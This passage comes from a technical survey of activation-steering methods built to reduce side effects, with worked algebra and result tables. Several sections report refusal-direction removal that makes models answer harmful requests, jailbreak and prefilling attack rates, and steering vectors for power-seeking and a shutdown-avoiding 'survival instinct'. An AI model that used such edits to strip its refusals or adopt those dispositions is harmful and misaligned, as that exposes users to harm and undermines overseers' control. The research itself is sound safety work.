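At the minimum, the gradient of the cost, 2Σδ, must be a multiple of d. Any other direction of movement that kept dᵀδ fixed would otherwise lower the cost. So δ is a multiple of Σ⁻¹d, and the requirement sets its size:

δ = bΣ⁻¹d / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

FishBack, by Wang and colleagues, uses the same formula with a matrix of output sensitivities in place of the matrix of protected readings. If nearly all the weight is on one reading, the edit leaves that reading almost unchanged. In the earlier flattery example, putting nearly all the weight on wordiness gives (3, −2.25), the corrected edit that held wordiness fixed.

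The difficulty is that nobody has a list of all the readings in a language model. Nguyen and colleagues consider taking them from a sparse autoencoder and giving more weight to features that are often or strongly active. This requires a good autoencoder for every layer being edited, and the resulting matrix ignores features that tend to be active together. They choose a simpler matrix, the second moments of ordinary activations:

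Σ = average of hhᵀ

Σ is computed like the covariance of ordinary activations, but without subtracting the mean, so δᵀΣδ is the average squared dot product between the edit δ and an ordinary activation. Penalizing this quantity pushes the edit away from directions in which ordinary activations are large.

Suppose again that Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], d = (1, 0) and b = 1. The inverse of Σ is a multiple of [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]], so the formula gives δ = (1, −0.8). The first entry rises by 1, as required, and the second falls by 0.8. The fall reduces the change in the sum of the two entries, which is weighted heavily because the entries usually move together. The disturbance δᵀΣδ is 1 − 1.28 + 0.64 = 0.36, compared with 1 for adding (1, 0).

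### COAST

Adding a vector usually changes an activation's length as well as its direction, which can upset later computation. Nguyen and colleagues' method, COAST, therefore requires the edited activation to keep its original length. After rescaling h and d to length one, it looks for the activation x that solves

minimise (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h) subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and dᵀx = α

In this formula α is the required cosine similarity between the edited activation and the target direction. The possible answers form something like a line of latitude on a globe whose pole is d. The search works as follows:

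1. Rotate h directly towards or away from d until it reaches the required latitude. This step on its own is a method called Slerp, and it is the best edit when all directions count equally.
2. Move along that latitude in the direction in which the cost falls fastest.
3. Multiply the result by the activation's original length.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that following the slope continuously from this starting point leads to the lowest possible cost. In their experiments they took a single step, so the edits were approximately optimal. They estimated Σ from 100,000 tokens of web text at each place they edited in the model.

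COAST was tested on four open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The edits changed whether a model refuses requests. The success rate in the table is the share of test requests on which an edit had the intended effect, and accuracy is the average over six short benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Both figures are averaged over a range of edit strengths.

| Model | Success: Slerp | Success: COAST | Accuracy: Slerp | Accuracy: COAST |
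|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

COAST kept accuracy up to 20% higher than the ordinary additive edit at the same success rate. But Slerp, which ignores Σ, did almost as well. Its accuracy differs from COAST's by at most 0.33 points, too little to show that either is better with only 100 questions per benchmark. Most of COAST's advantage over addition therefore seems to come from features it shares with Slerp. These include the fixed length and an adjustment that makes the required alignment proportional to the activation's existing alignment with d, so the edit can weaken or reverse a reading but never enlarge it.

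On Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations between the damage measure and accuracy are below −0.9, but they are weak evidence for this choice of Σ because they pool the additive edit and COAST at many strengths. The comparison with Slerp is a better test of Σ because it holds the required alignment fixed. COAST's step is small enough that it can't raise the measured damage, yet accuracy hardly changed. A longer search might show a larger benefit. COAST adds little computation, slowing text generation by 0.9 to 4% compared with no edit.

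### Protecting readings and staying natural

Because ordinary activations supply Σ, a designer could use the same matrix for a different purpose, which is to keep the edited activation typical of those the model normally produces. The usual measure of how unusual a movement is uses the inverse, δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. It is small when the entries change together in the way that they normally vary together. Minimising it under the same requirement gives

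δ = bΣd / (dᵀΣd)

In the example this is (1, 0.8), so the second entry rises by as much as it fell before. The table assumes that activations follow a Gaussian distribution and that the original activation is at the mean of that distribution. The table's last column compares the probability density at the edited activation with the density at the mean.

| Edit | Weighted change in readings, δᵀΣδ | Unusualness, δᵀΣ⁻¹δ | Density compared with the mean |
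|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.8), Σ penalty | 0.36 | 8.11 | 2% |
| (1, 0), plain addition | 1.00 | 2.78 | 25% |
| (1, 0.8), Σ⁻¹ penalty | 2.92 | 1.00 | 61% |

Protecting other readings and staying within the natural distribution can thus require opposite edits. This is an inference from the algebra, not an experimental finding. The Σ penalty is large for edits along directions in which activations commonly vary, since many readings depend on those directions, while the Σ⁻¹ penalty is small for the same edits because the edited activation still looks ordinary.

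If the two entries stand for "woman" and "health worker", the Σ⁻¹ edit follows the correlation between them and makes health work more likely, while the Σ edit goes against the correlation and makes health work less likely than before. Only plain addition leaves the second entry unchanged. A designer who wants to preserve a particular behaviour should therefore include its reading in Σ explicitly, and not assume that general activation statistics will preserve it.

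The difference of means, m, is one of the natural edits. The best linear classifier for two groups with the same covariance uses the direction Σ⁻¹m, and using that direction as d in the Σ⁻¹ edit gives a multiple of m. This helps explain why the ordinary steering vector also changes correlated concepts. However, covariances describe only the overall shape of the distribution, so an activation can have a typical value of δᵀΣ⁻¹δ and still be unlike anything the model produces. Other methods directly train edits to move activations towards natural ones.

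### Edits that vanish on preserved activations

An edit with a low average cost can still do serious damage to one important prompt. A null-space constraint asks for more: the edit must be zero on every activation in a preservation set. A fixed vector can't satisfy this unless it is itself zero, so the edit has to depend on the activation. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, use

h' = h + λΔh

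Here Δ is a matrix and λ sets the strength. They want the model to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, while behaving as before on harmless prompts. The calculation has three steps:

1. Collect activations from harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix H, and find the directions in which they have almost no size. These are the eigenvectors of HHᵀ with the smallest eigenvalues.
2. Build a matrix P that keeps only an activation's component along those directions.
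3. Write Δ as BP, and calculate B by regularised linear regression so that Δh is close to a refusal vector r when h comes from a harmful prompt.

Suppose activations have two entries, the harmless ones are (1, 1) and (2, 2), and a harmful one is (2, 0). The harmless activations have no component along (1, −1), so the edit can use the difference between the entries, Δh = r(h₁ − h₂)/2. This is zero on both harmless activations and exactly r on the harmful one. But a new harmless prompt with activation (2, 1.6) would get 0.2r, and a disguised harmful prompt at (2, 1.9) would get only 0.05r. The constraint leaves the sampled activations and all their linear combinations unchanged, whatever prompts produce them.

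Sheng and colleagues compared the method with adding r to every activation. The table's figures for refused attacks are averages over seven kinds of jailbreak. The general score combines how readily the model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous, how well it follows instructions, and how accurate it is on two mathematics tests.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
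| Attacks refused, no edit | 48.0% | 20.6% | 24.7% |
| Attacks refused, r added everywhere | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Attacks refused, null-space edit | 91.9% | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| General score, no edit | 67.1 | 77.6 | 63.8 |
| General score, r added everywhere | 29.1 | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| General score, null-space edit | 67.3 | 75.9 | 62.4 |

The null-space edit produced slightly fewer refusals than the constant vector but avoided nearly all the damage. It lowered the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the models answered by only 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points, whereas the constant vector lowered it from 92.4% to 4.0% on Llama. This is strong evidence that an edit causes less drift when it depends on the activation.

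The null-space edit did worst on attacks that it didn't separate well from harmless prompts. On Llama, it stopped only 63% of one kind of jailbreak, while the constant vector stopped all of them. Goyal and Daumé suggested that disguised requests have activations close to those of harmless ones, and a null-space constraint would leave such requests mostly unedited.

The constraint is also only approximate. A large sample of harmless activations usually has some component in every direction, so Sheng and colleagues treat a chosen percentage of the smallest eigenvalues as zero. A higher percentage lets the edit use more directions but increases its effect on harmless prompts.

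*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports that its method, which scales the edit at each token by a single number, achieves better trade-offs than AlphaSteer on three models. AlphaSteer did particularly badly on Qwen2.5-7B, although Sheng and colleagues report that the same model refused 97.3% of attacks with AlphaSteer. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, but it suggests that the null-space edit's performance depends on how and where people apply it.

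### Keeping attention on the right tokens

An edit can also cause drift by making the model look at the wrong part of its input. In each attention head, the current token has a query vector q, and each earlier token j has a key vector kⱼ. The head gives token j a score of q·kⱼ/√n, where n is the length of the vectors, and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. If an edit adds λr to the query, the score changes by

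λ r·kⱼ / √n

Raising every score by the same amount leaves the attention weights unchanged, so the edit's effect on them depends on how r aligns with the differences between keys. If one important token has a score of 3 and ten unimportant ones have a score of 0, the important token gets 67% of the attention. If the edit raises only the other ten scores, by 1 each, that share falls to 42%.

Luo and colleagues found that steering queries moves a head's attention away from its "focus" tokens, the few that normally receive most of it, and that this shift is a major cause of lost ability. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 typically received 80% of a head's attention. Stronger edits moved more of that attention to the other tokens.

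An edit to the query acts only by changing the relative scores, so removing every part of r that changes them would remove the edit's whole effect. Luo and colleagues tried removing only the main directions in which keys vary. When they had removed directions covering 20% of the variation, the edit had already lost most of its effect on truthfulness.

Their method, SKOP, removes less. It takes the difference Δk between the key of a focus token and that of an unimportant one, and averages over many such pairs to get the matrix M = average of ΔkΔkᵀ. The expected squared change in the score gap between the two kinds of token is then

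(λ²/n) rᵀMr

This has the same form as the weighted cost of an edit, with differences between keys as the protected readings. SKOP removes r's components along the top eigenvectors of M, using enough eigenvectors to account for 90% of the sum of M's eigenvalues. It does this only in the fifth of heads where rᵀMr is largest relative to the length of r. The edit can still shift attention among the focus tokens. Luo and colleagues think this is how it keeps most of its effect, though they haven't tested this in isolation.

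The table shows their results on Llama-3.1-8B. A judge model scored power-seeking and corrigibility from 1 to 4, and higher scores mean more of the behaviour the edit aimed for. The other rows are percentages.

| | No edit | Query edit | Query edit with SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Corrigibility | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
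| Instruction following | 26.2 | 11.5 | 25.0 |
| Science questions | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| Common sense | 70.5 | 38.3 | 65.2 |
| Mathematics | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |

SKOP kept almost all of the target effect. The average of the four ability scores fell by 7%, compared with 55% for the uncorrected edit. Some steering methods produced larger target effects but reduced ability scores much more. One that edits the input to attention raised the truthfulness score to 81.6 and cut the mathematics score to 10.2.

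Redirected attention can lead to errors. In one example, the model with the uncorrected power-seeking edit claimed that a mathematics problem didn't give the price of a pizza, although the price was in the prompt. With SKOP, the model solved the problem and still added the power-seeking content.

Attention is easier to disrupt in long inputs, where one relevant sentence may be surrounded by thousands of irrelevant tokens. Luo and colleagues steered the model to put its answers in quotation marks while it searched a long text for a hidden fact. At 16,000 tokens, the model found the fact 98% of the time without an edit, 73% with the uncorrected edit, and 88% with SKOP. It put 36% of its answers in quotation marks with the uncorrected edit and 72% with SKOP, so protecting attention also strengthened the target effect. In the shortest texts, of 1,000 tokens, SKOP produced quotation marks slightly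 less often than the uncorrected edit, at 85% against 89%.

SKOP needs examples of the tasks on which attention should stay the same, but 250 were enough for a clear improvement. Examples from a single subject worked about as well as a mixture. The formula applies only to edits of the query. An edit to the residual stream also changes the keys, the input to the MLP and the information that attention copies, so preserving the query's score gaps wouldn't prevent these other changes.

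### Linear guarantees in a nonlinear model

LEACE and mean matching make the groups' average activations equal, but later layers can respond to other differences between the groups. Suppose a reading is always 0 for men's biographies and is +1 or −1, equally often, for women's. The means are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing, but an MLP that computes the reading's absolute value can still recover gender perfectly. Matching the covariance would remove this difference in spread, but groups with the same mean and covariance can still have differently shaped distributions.

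*Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that even a linear score can still be useful for ranking when both groups have the same mean. Suppose the score is always 0 in one group, and in the other is +1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both groups average zero, but a cut-off at 0.5 would sort 95% of the activations correctly if the groups are equally large. LEACE's guarantee doesn't exclude this, because it covers convex losses, which penalise the rare −9 heavily. Belrose and colleagues doubt that anyone can hide a concept from all nonlinear classifiers without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data arose.

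The statistics also go out of date once an edit is applied, because an edit at one layer changes the activations that reach the next. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit LEACE to the first layer, apply it, collect the new activations at the second layer, and repeat the process through the last layer. They used this procedure to erase part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from every layer of several models. They measured the damage in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text, which rises as the model's predictions get worse. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, LEACE raised it from 0.69 to 1.73. An older linear eraser that ignores correlations between entries raised it to 3.24, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69.

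The gap between 1.73 and 3.24 is good evidence that using the covariance reduces unnecessary damage, since both methods removed the same concept. The rise that remains with LEACE is harder to interpret. A model needs information about parts of speech to predict text, so some loss is part of the intended change, and we can't tell from the experiment how much of the rise is drift.

When a null-space constraint makes an edit exactly zero on every token of a prompt, all later computation stays the same, even in a nonlinear model. If the edit is only close to zero, later layers can amplify its effect. Limiting the effect of a nonzero edit requires information from the rest of the model. A designer can estimate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activations, as in FishBack, or train the edit with a penalty on changes in the output.

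## Training an edit with a penalty on unwanted change

Means and covariances can't fully capture how a model's later layers change an edit's effect. Gradient descent can take those layers into account because each step runs the edited model, measures the target effect and the drift, and adjusts the edit to strengthen the effect and reduce the drift. But it needs examples of what should change and what should stay the same, and an edit trained on a few dozen examples may preserve only behaviour that resembles them.

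### Gradient descent through a frozen model

Training a steering vector works like training a neural network, except that the model's weights stay fixed and the few thousand entries of v are the only numbers that change. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Take a few target prompts, with the answers the edited model should give, and a few prompts from the preservation set.
2. Run the model on the target prompts with v added at the chosen layer. L_target is usually minus the log-probability of the desired answers.
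3. Run the model on the preservation prompts with and without v. L_preserve can be the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities.
4. Work backwards from the output to the layer of the edit to find how a small change in each entry of v would alter L_target + w · L_preserve. This list of sensitivities is the gradient.
5. Subtract a small multiple of the gradient from v. The multiple is the learning rate.

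A small example shows what the weight w does. Suppose v = (a, b) has a target effect of a + b, so either entry can produce it, and causes drift of 0.1a² + b², so the second entry does most of the harm. The designer wants an effect of 1 and minimises

(1 − a − b)² + w(0.1a² + b²)

If training starts from (0.5, 0.5), which already has the full effect, and w is 1, the gradient is (0.1, 1.0). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step gives (0.49, 0.40). This step mostly shrinks the harmful second entry, but it also reduces the effect to 0.89. On the next step, the target loss therefore pushes the first entry back to 0.50 while the second keeps falling. Training eventually settles at (0.83, 0.08).

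| Weight w | Final vector | Target effect | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.00 | 0.275 |
| 0.1 | (0.90, 0.09) | 0.99 | 0.089 |
| 1 | (0.83, 0.08) | 0.92 | 0.076 |
| 4 | (0.67, 0.07) | 0.73 | 0.049 |
| 20 | (0.32, 0.03) | 0.35 | 0.011 |

A weight of 0.1 removes two thirds of the drift with almost no loss of the intended effect, because the starting vector got half of its effect from the wrong entry. Raising the weight further reduces drift only by weakening the edit. The effect of a given weight depends on the scale of the two losses, so weights from different papers can't be compared directly.

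Working backwards requires a target loss that changes smoothly with v. A score for a finished text doesn't, because a small change in v either alters a sampled token or leaves it alone. Entesari and colleagues estimate the gradient by sampling instead. Their method, MISVO, trains a separate vector u_t for each position in the answer to a single prompt. It generates K answers, obtains a score R for each from any outside judge, and updates each vector:

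u_t ← u_t + η[(1/K) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄ᵢ)Wᵀ(eᵢ − pᵢ) − wF_t u_t]

Here η is the learning rate, R̄ᵢ is the average score of the other answers, and W is the matrix that turns the last activation into token scores. The vector pᵢ holds the next-token probabilities, and eᵢ has a 1 for the token that answer i used and 0 elsewhere. The sum makes the tokens of better-than-average answers more likely. The term wF_t u_t pulls the vector back. F_t is the unedited model's matrix of output sensitivities (earlier called G), so MISVO can estimate it once from its first batch of answers and reuse it.

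Entesari and colleagues prove that this pull matches the gradient of the KL divergence over whole answers when the vectors are small, with an error that grows as the square of their size, so the guarantee doesn't cover large edits. In tests on human-preference and coding tasks, MISVO achieved the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task. Its answers were about as diverse and coherent as those obtained by sampling the same number of unedited answers and keeping the best.

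### Keeping harmless answers fixed

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to find directions that control whether a model refuses a request. They wanted to understand refusal, although an attacker could use the same directions to remove it. Their method, refusal direction optimisation, trains a direction r of length one to minimise

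L_answer + 0.2 · L_refuse + w · L_retain

L_answer is low when the model answers harmful requests after the edit removes r from every activation (h' = h − (r·h)r). L_refuse is low when the model refuses harmless requests after the edit adds r at one layer. L_retain is the KL divergence KL(original‖edited) on harmless requests, with r removed from the edited model's activations, averaged over about 30 tokens of an ordinary answer. The researchers set w to 1 in their main experiments.

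The training needs example answers to harmful requests and example refusals of harmless ones. Wollschläger and colleagues generated both by steering the same model with a difference-of-means vector, so they needed a working edit before they could train one with fewer side effects.

The table compares the two directions on five of the seven models tested. The success columns show how often removing the direction succeeded on a set of harmful requests, and TruthfulQA is a test of common misconceptions. All figures are percentages.

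| Model | Success: difference of means | Success: trained | TruthfulQA: no edit | TruthfulQA: difference of means | TruthfulQA: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.6 | 79.9 | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1 | 76.8 | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.7 | 80.3 | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.2 | 69.3 | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 76.2 | 75.7 | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

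Across all seven models, the trained direction had about the same target effect as the other direction but reduced the drop in TruthfulQA scores by an average of 40%. Scores on knowledge, science and mathematics tests changed little with either direction.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the retention term, because the two methods also differ in how they find a direction that produces the target behaviour. A separate experiment on Qwen 2.5 3B varied only w. Raising w to 4 steadily reduced the damage to benchmark scores and barely affected the success rate, but above 4 the success rate dropped sharply. Several values of w beat the difference of means on both measures, so the benefit didn't depend on a single setting.

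The retention term also gives a designer more choice about where to edit. On Qwen 2.5 7B, Wollschläger and colleagues tested difference-of-means vectors from many layers and token positions. Only one vector reliably induced refusals while keeping the KL divergence on harmless requests below their threshold. With gradient descent, the designer can choose a layer first and then search for a direction that works there.

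A preservation loss can protect a model's internal readings as well as its output. Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal directions perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction, but removing one direction still changed the readings along the other in later layers. They then added a loss that penalises such changes across the first 90% of the layers, and found several directions that affect refusal but barely change each other's readings. Because results varied widely between runs, they trained five candidates for each direction and kept the best.

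### Matching activations at a later layer

An edit can weaken a model's refusals even when its purpose has nothing to do with safety. *Steering Externalities* (2026) measured the KL divergence between original and steered versions of Gemma-7B at each token. One edit made the model more compliant, and another made it write in JSON. For both, the divergence was highest in the first few tokens of the answer. These tokens matter because a model that starts by refusing or agreeing to help usually continues that way.

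Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, try to repair such vectors. OPIUM starts from an existing steering vector v_A and trains a replacement v to minimise

‖z(v, x_A) − z(v_A, x_A)‖² + w‖z(v, x_B) − z(0, x_B)‖²

while keeping v the same length as v_A. Here z(v, x) is the activation for the last token of prompt x, at a layer after the edit, when the model runs with v. On target prompts x_A, the new vector should have the same result as the old one. On protected prompts x_B, it should have the same result as no edit at all. The fixed length prevents training from meeting the second requirement by simply shrinking the vector. Aravindan and colleagues call the method training-free because it leaves the model's weights alone, though it does train the vector.

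The comparison has to take place at a later layer. At the layer of the edit, the edit moves every activation by the same amount on every prompt, so the two terms would be proportional to ‖v − v_A‖² and w‖v‖². With the length fixed, the best v would be v_A. OPIUM can work only because later layers respond differently to the same vector on different prompts.

Aravindan and colleagues tested this method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with vectors for corrigibility and for a "survival instinct", a preference for avoiding shutdown. Each training run took minutes and used 32 target prompts, plus 32 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark as protected prompts. They used 80 multiple-choice questions to measure the target effect and 320 other HarmBench requests to measure harmful compliance.

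On Qwen, the original corrigibility vector raised harmful compliance from 28.7% to 45.0%. The result with OPIUM depended on the comparison layer:

| Comparison layer (edit at layer 18) | Harmful compliance | Target score |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 28.4% | 68.7% |
| 24 | 26.6% | 68.7% |
| 26 | 32.2% | 69.0% |
| Final output scores | 34.1% | 70.7% |

OPIUM removed much of the side effect in every row, but whether compliance ended above or below the unedited level depended on a choice that the researchers have no principled way to make. For the survival vector on Llama, comparing the final output scores worked best. Their main results show the best optimised vector in each case, so the method looks more dependable there than in these rows.

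Aravindan and colleagues also tried removing the refusal direction from v_A, which takes one line of algebra. This didn't fully restore refusals on Qwen, and it weakened the target effect on Llama. These results fit the finding that perpendicular refusal directions can still affect each other.

A higher weight on the protected prompts didn't reliably make the model safer. For the survival vector on Llama, raising w from 1 to 10 lowered harmful compliance from 21.2% to 15.9%, but weights of 15 to 25 gave 17 to 18%. For the corrigibility vector on Qwen, compliance rose from 33.1% to 34.7% as w rose from 10 to 25, a difference of about five requests out of 320 that may be noise. The penalty's squared distance treats every direction in the activation as equally important, although only some of them affect whether the model refuses. It also covers only the last prompt token, so it doesn't directly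 measure drift later in the answer.

OPIUM can also make a refusal vector more selective. In this version, the reference is the model with the refusal vector for harmful requests and the unedited model for harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of requests the model answered. For harmless requests, only full answers count.

| | Qwen: harmless | Qwen: harmful | Llama: harmless | Llama: harmful |
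|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 56.3 | 32.5 | 43.7 | 25.3 |
| Refusal vector | 38.4 | 14.1 | 39.0 | 15.3 |
| OPIUM | 61.3 | 27.5 | 41.0 | 20.3 |

On Llama, OPIUM's figures are almost exactly halfway between those for no edit and those for the full refusal vector. A refusal vector at about half strength might have done as well, but the comparison doesn't include one. The result on Qwen is better, because the model answered more harmless requests and refused more harmful ones than it did without an edit. But OPIUM's edit still lost almost three quarters of the protection that the refusal vector had added.

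Each new vector needs its own OPIUM run. The two references can also conflict. Aravindan and colleagues give the example of an edit that makes a model answer in another language. The unedited model refuses harmful requests in English, so making the edited model match those refusals would push it back towards English.

### Building a vector from measured effects

OPIUM protects whatever its examples happen to show. A designer can instead measure what many vectors do to a model's text, then use those measurements to construct a vector with few side effects. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, call their version SAE-Targeted Steering, or SAE-TS. Their procedure for Gemma-2-2B was:

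1. Add a vector x at layer 12 and generate short texts.
2. Feed the texts back through the model and record how active each of 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features is on average. Subtract the averages for unedited texts to get the list of effects y.
3. Repeat this for 50,000 vectors and fit a linear formula, ŷ = xM + b, that predicts the effects of any vector.
4. To increase feature j, use the vector s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖, rescaled to length one.

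M_j is the column of M for feature j, so the first term is the direction that raises that feature fastest. The list b contains the effects that the formula predicts regardless of the vector. Because (xM)·b equals x·(Mb), Mb is the direction that most strengthens this common pattern. Subtracting it counteracts side effects that many edits share, but doesn't hold every other feature fixed.

A feature's own direction can be a poor steering vector because the autoencoder's labels describe what activates the feature, not what adding its direction does to the text. Measuring the text shows that these can differ. One feature in Gemma was active on the names of months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", but adding its direction made the model write the digits of years, presumably because a year often comes next. Similarly, adding the direction of a feature active on "say" raised a feature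 for "hello".

Chalnev and colleagues steered the model towards nine topics, such as weddings, London and anger, as it continued the words "I think". GPT-4o mini rated each text for topic and coherence, and the researchers scaled both ratings to between 0 and 1 and multiplied them. With each method at its best strength, SAE-TS averaged 0.36 and scored highest on seven of the nine topics. Steering with a difference of means averaged 0.22, and steering with the feature's own direction averaged 0.13.

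These scores are good evidence that SAE-TS produces coherent, on-topic text, but weaker evidence of low drift, since coherent text can differ from the original in many ways. At very high strengths, for example, the London vector produced text almost entirely about fashion shows and art exhibitions. The method can also target only concepts that the autoencoder represents as features. Both models in the study were base models, which haven't been trained as chatbots. On the larger one, Gemma-2-9B, a difference of means sometimes did better than SAE-TS.

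### Training the model to tolerate the edit

A designer who can change the model's weights has another option, which is to train the model so that steering does less damage. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, introduced this approach as KL-then-steer. They started from Llama-2-7B chat and trained it to minimise the average of

KL(trained model with v‖original model without v)

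on ordinary conversations. Each batch used a different vector, built from sentences about a concept such as crime or anger, with a random strength and sign. One batch in eight had no vector, to keep the unsteered model close to the original. Training took about 12 hours on one GPU and changed a set of small matrices added to the model's weights.

Stickland and colleagues trained a model so that steering vectors no longer affected its responses to ordinary prompts, but a vector for caution still affected its responses to jailbreaks. This kind of training could easily make steering useless, and they think it didn't here because the conversations they trained on look quite different from jailbreaks.

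The attacks in the table's prefilling column supply the start of a harmful answer and let the model continue. GPT-4 scored helpfulness out of 10.

| Model | Edit strength | Jailbreak success | Prefilling success | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
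| KL-then-steer | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |

At a strength of 0.5, training removed more than half of the drop in helpfulness and left the effect on attacks about the same. At 0.75, helpfulness still fell by almost 1.5 points. The edit was also weak, since most prefilling attacks succeeded even at the highest strength.

The abstract reports a 44% fall in jailbreak success, but that figure is for KL-then-steer combined with separate safety training. The main table gives a success rate of 13.5% for this combination, down about a third from 20.3%. Safety training alone reached 14.3%, so it accounts for most of the improvement.

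### Replacing one layer

In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrain only the part of the model that receives the edit. STR, short for supervised transcoder replacement, replaces the MLP at one layer with a transcoder, a network that turns the MLP's input into a long list of features, most of them zero, and uses those features to approximate the MLP's output. They suspect that edits to an ordinary MLP cause drift because behaviours share the same numbers, and that an edit can separate the behaviours better when it acts on a sparse list of features.

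The transcoders have 65,536 features in the two Gemma models and 131,072 in Llama. Before training, Yu and colleagues select the 256 features that best distinguish positive from negative examples of the target behaviour, and only these can receive an edit. They then train the transcoder together with a temporary steering vector u, with the rest of the model frozen. The total loss is the sum of three losses, each with a weight of 1:

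- L_target, with u on, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired answer.
- L_protect, with u on, is KL(original‖edited) on protected prompts.
- L_off, with u off, is the KL divergence between the original and the new model, averaged over target prompts, protected prompts and general text.

After training, the researchers freeze the transcoder and discard u. They can then calculate or train a new vector for the 256 features with an existing method, even one without its own preservation loss. L_protect has already trained the layer to limit the damage from an edit, and L_off is meant to stop the replacement from changing the model when no edit is applied.

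The STR experiments used three kinds of vector: a difference of means, a vector trained on the target loss alone, and OPIUM. The target behaviour was corrigibility, measured by the probability of the corrigible answer on 716 two-choice questions. The protected behaviour was refusing harmful requests. All the protected prompts came from SALAD-Bench, and the main test used 1,073 requests from three other datasets.

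On Gemma-3-12B, the vector trained on the target alone produced harmful compliance of 34.97% in the original model and 12.91% in the model with the replacement. The unedited original complied with 10.92%. The corrigibility score rose from 82.02% to 84.13%, so the lower compliance didn't come at the cost of a lower target score. The other corrigibility scores for this vector show where the gain came from:

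| | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no edit | 77.11% | 76.71% | 73.15% |
| Original model, edited | 79.74% | 74.10% | 82.02% |
| With replacement, no edit | 78.50% | 79.25% | 78.19% |
| With replacement, edited | 79.57% | 84.73% | 84.13% |

On Gemma-3-12B, installing the replacement layer raised the score by 5 points even with the edit off. Switching the edit on added another 5.9 points, compared with 8.9 in the original model. The new layer had thus absorbed some of the target behaviour, which is drift for anyone who wants the original model back when the edit is off. The edit's weaker effect on the replacement may explain part of the fall in side effects. It can't easily explain all of it, because the edit kept two thirds of its effect while the rise in harmful compliance shrank by more than nine tenths. Testing several strengths would settle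 this by allowing compliance to be compared at equal target effects, but Yu and colleagues used only one, α = 2.

On Gemma-3-12B, about 90% of the average gain over the edited original came from questions about accepting changes that would make the model less helpful, honest or harmless. Scores on questions about accepting changes in the opposite direction fell slightly.

STR added little where the vector already caused little harm. On Llama, harmful compliance was 17.41% with OPIUM alone, compared with 17.16% without an edit. Adding STR lowered it by 0.86 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.79 to a rise of 1.02, so the improvement is not distinguishable from zero. The corrigibility score also fell by 0.57 points, with an interval that excludes zero. On this evidence, a designer whose vector already causes little harm has no reason to replace a layer, especially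 since Llama's transcoder has about 1.1 billion parameters, more than a tenth as many as the whole model.

The study covers one target behaviour and one protected behaviour. It didn't measure whether the edited models refused harmless requests, even though extra refusals would improve the safety score. On Llama, the difference-of-means vector with STR lowered harmful compliance from 17.16% to 14.41%, so the edited model may have become more cautious in general.

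### Protection beyond the preservation set

Yu and colleagues' results also show how far protection learned from one dataset extends to others. The table compares harmful compliance on held-out SALAD-Bench requests with harmful compliance on the three unseen datasets. "Target-only" is the vector trained without a preservation loss.

| | Gemma-3-4B: SALAD | Gemma-3-4B: unseen | Llama-3.1-8B: SALAD | Llama-3.1-8B: unseen | Gemma-3-12B: SALAD | Gemma-3-12B: unseen |
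|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 4.60% | 11.44% | 2.44% | 17.16% | 3.07% | 10.92% |
| Target-only | 36.12% | 42.46% | 4.97% | 20.37% | 29.29% | 34.97% |
| OPIUM | 29.96% | 38.85% | 2.58% | 17.41% | 22.78% | 26.33% |
| Target-only with STR | 5.72% | 14.42% | 2.93% | 15.36% | 3.63% | 12.91% |

STR's protection carried over well to new datasets of the same kind. It removed 98% of the rise in compliance on SALAD-Bench and 92% on the unseen datasets for Gemma-3-12B, and 96% and 90% for Gemma-3-4B. The small drop suggests that the replacement learned something about harmful requests in general, beyond the wording of SALAD-Bench.

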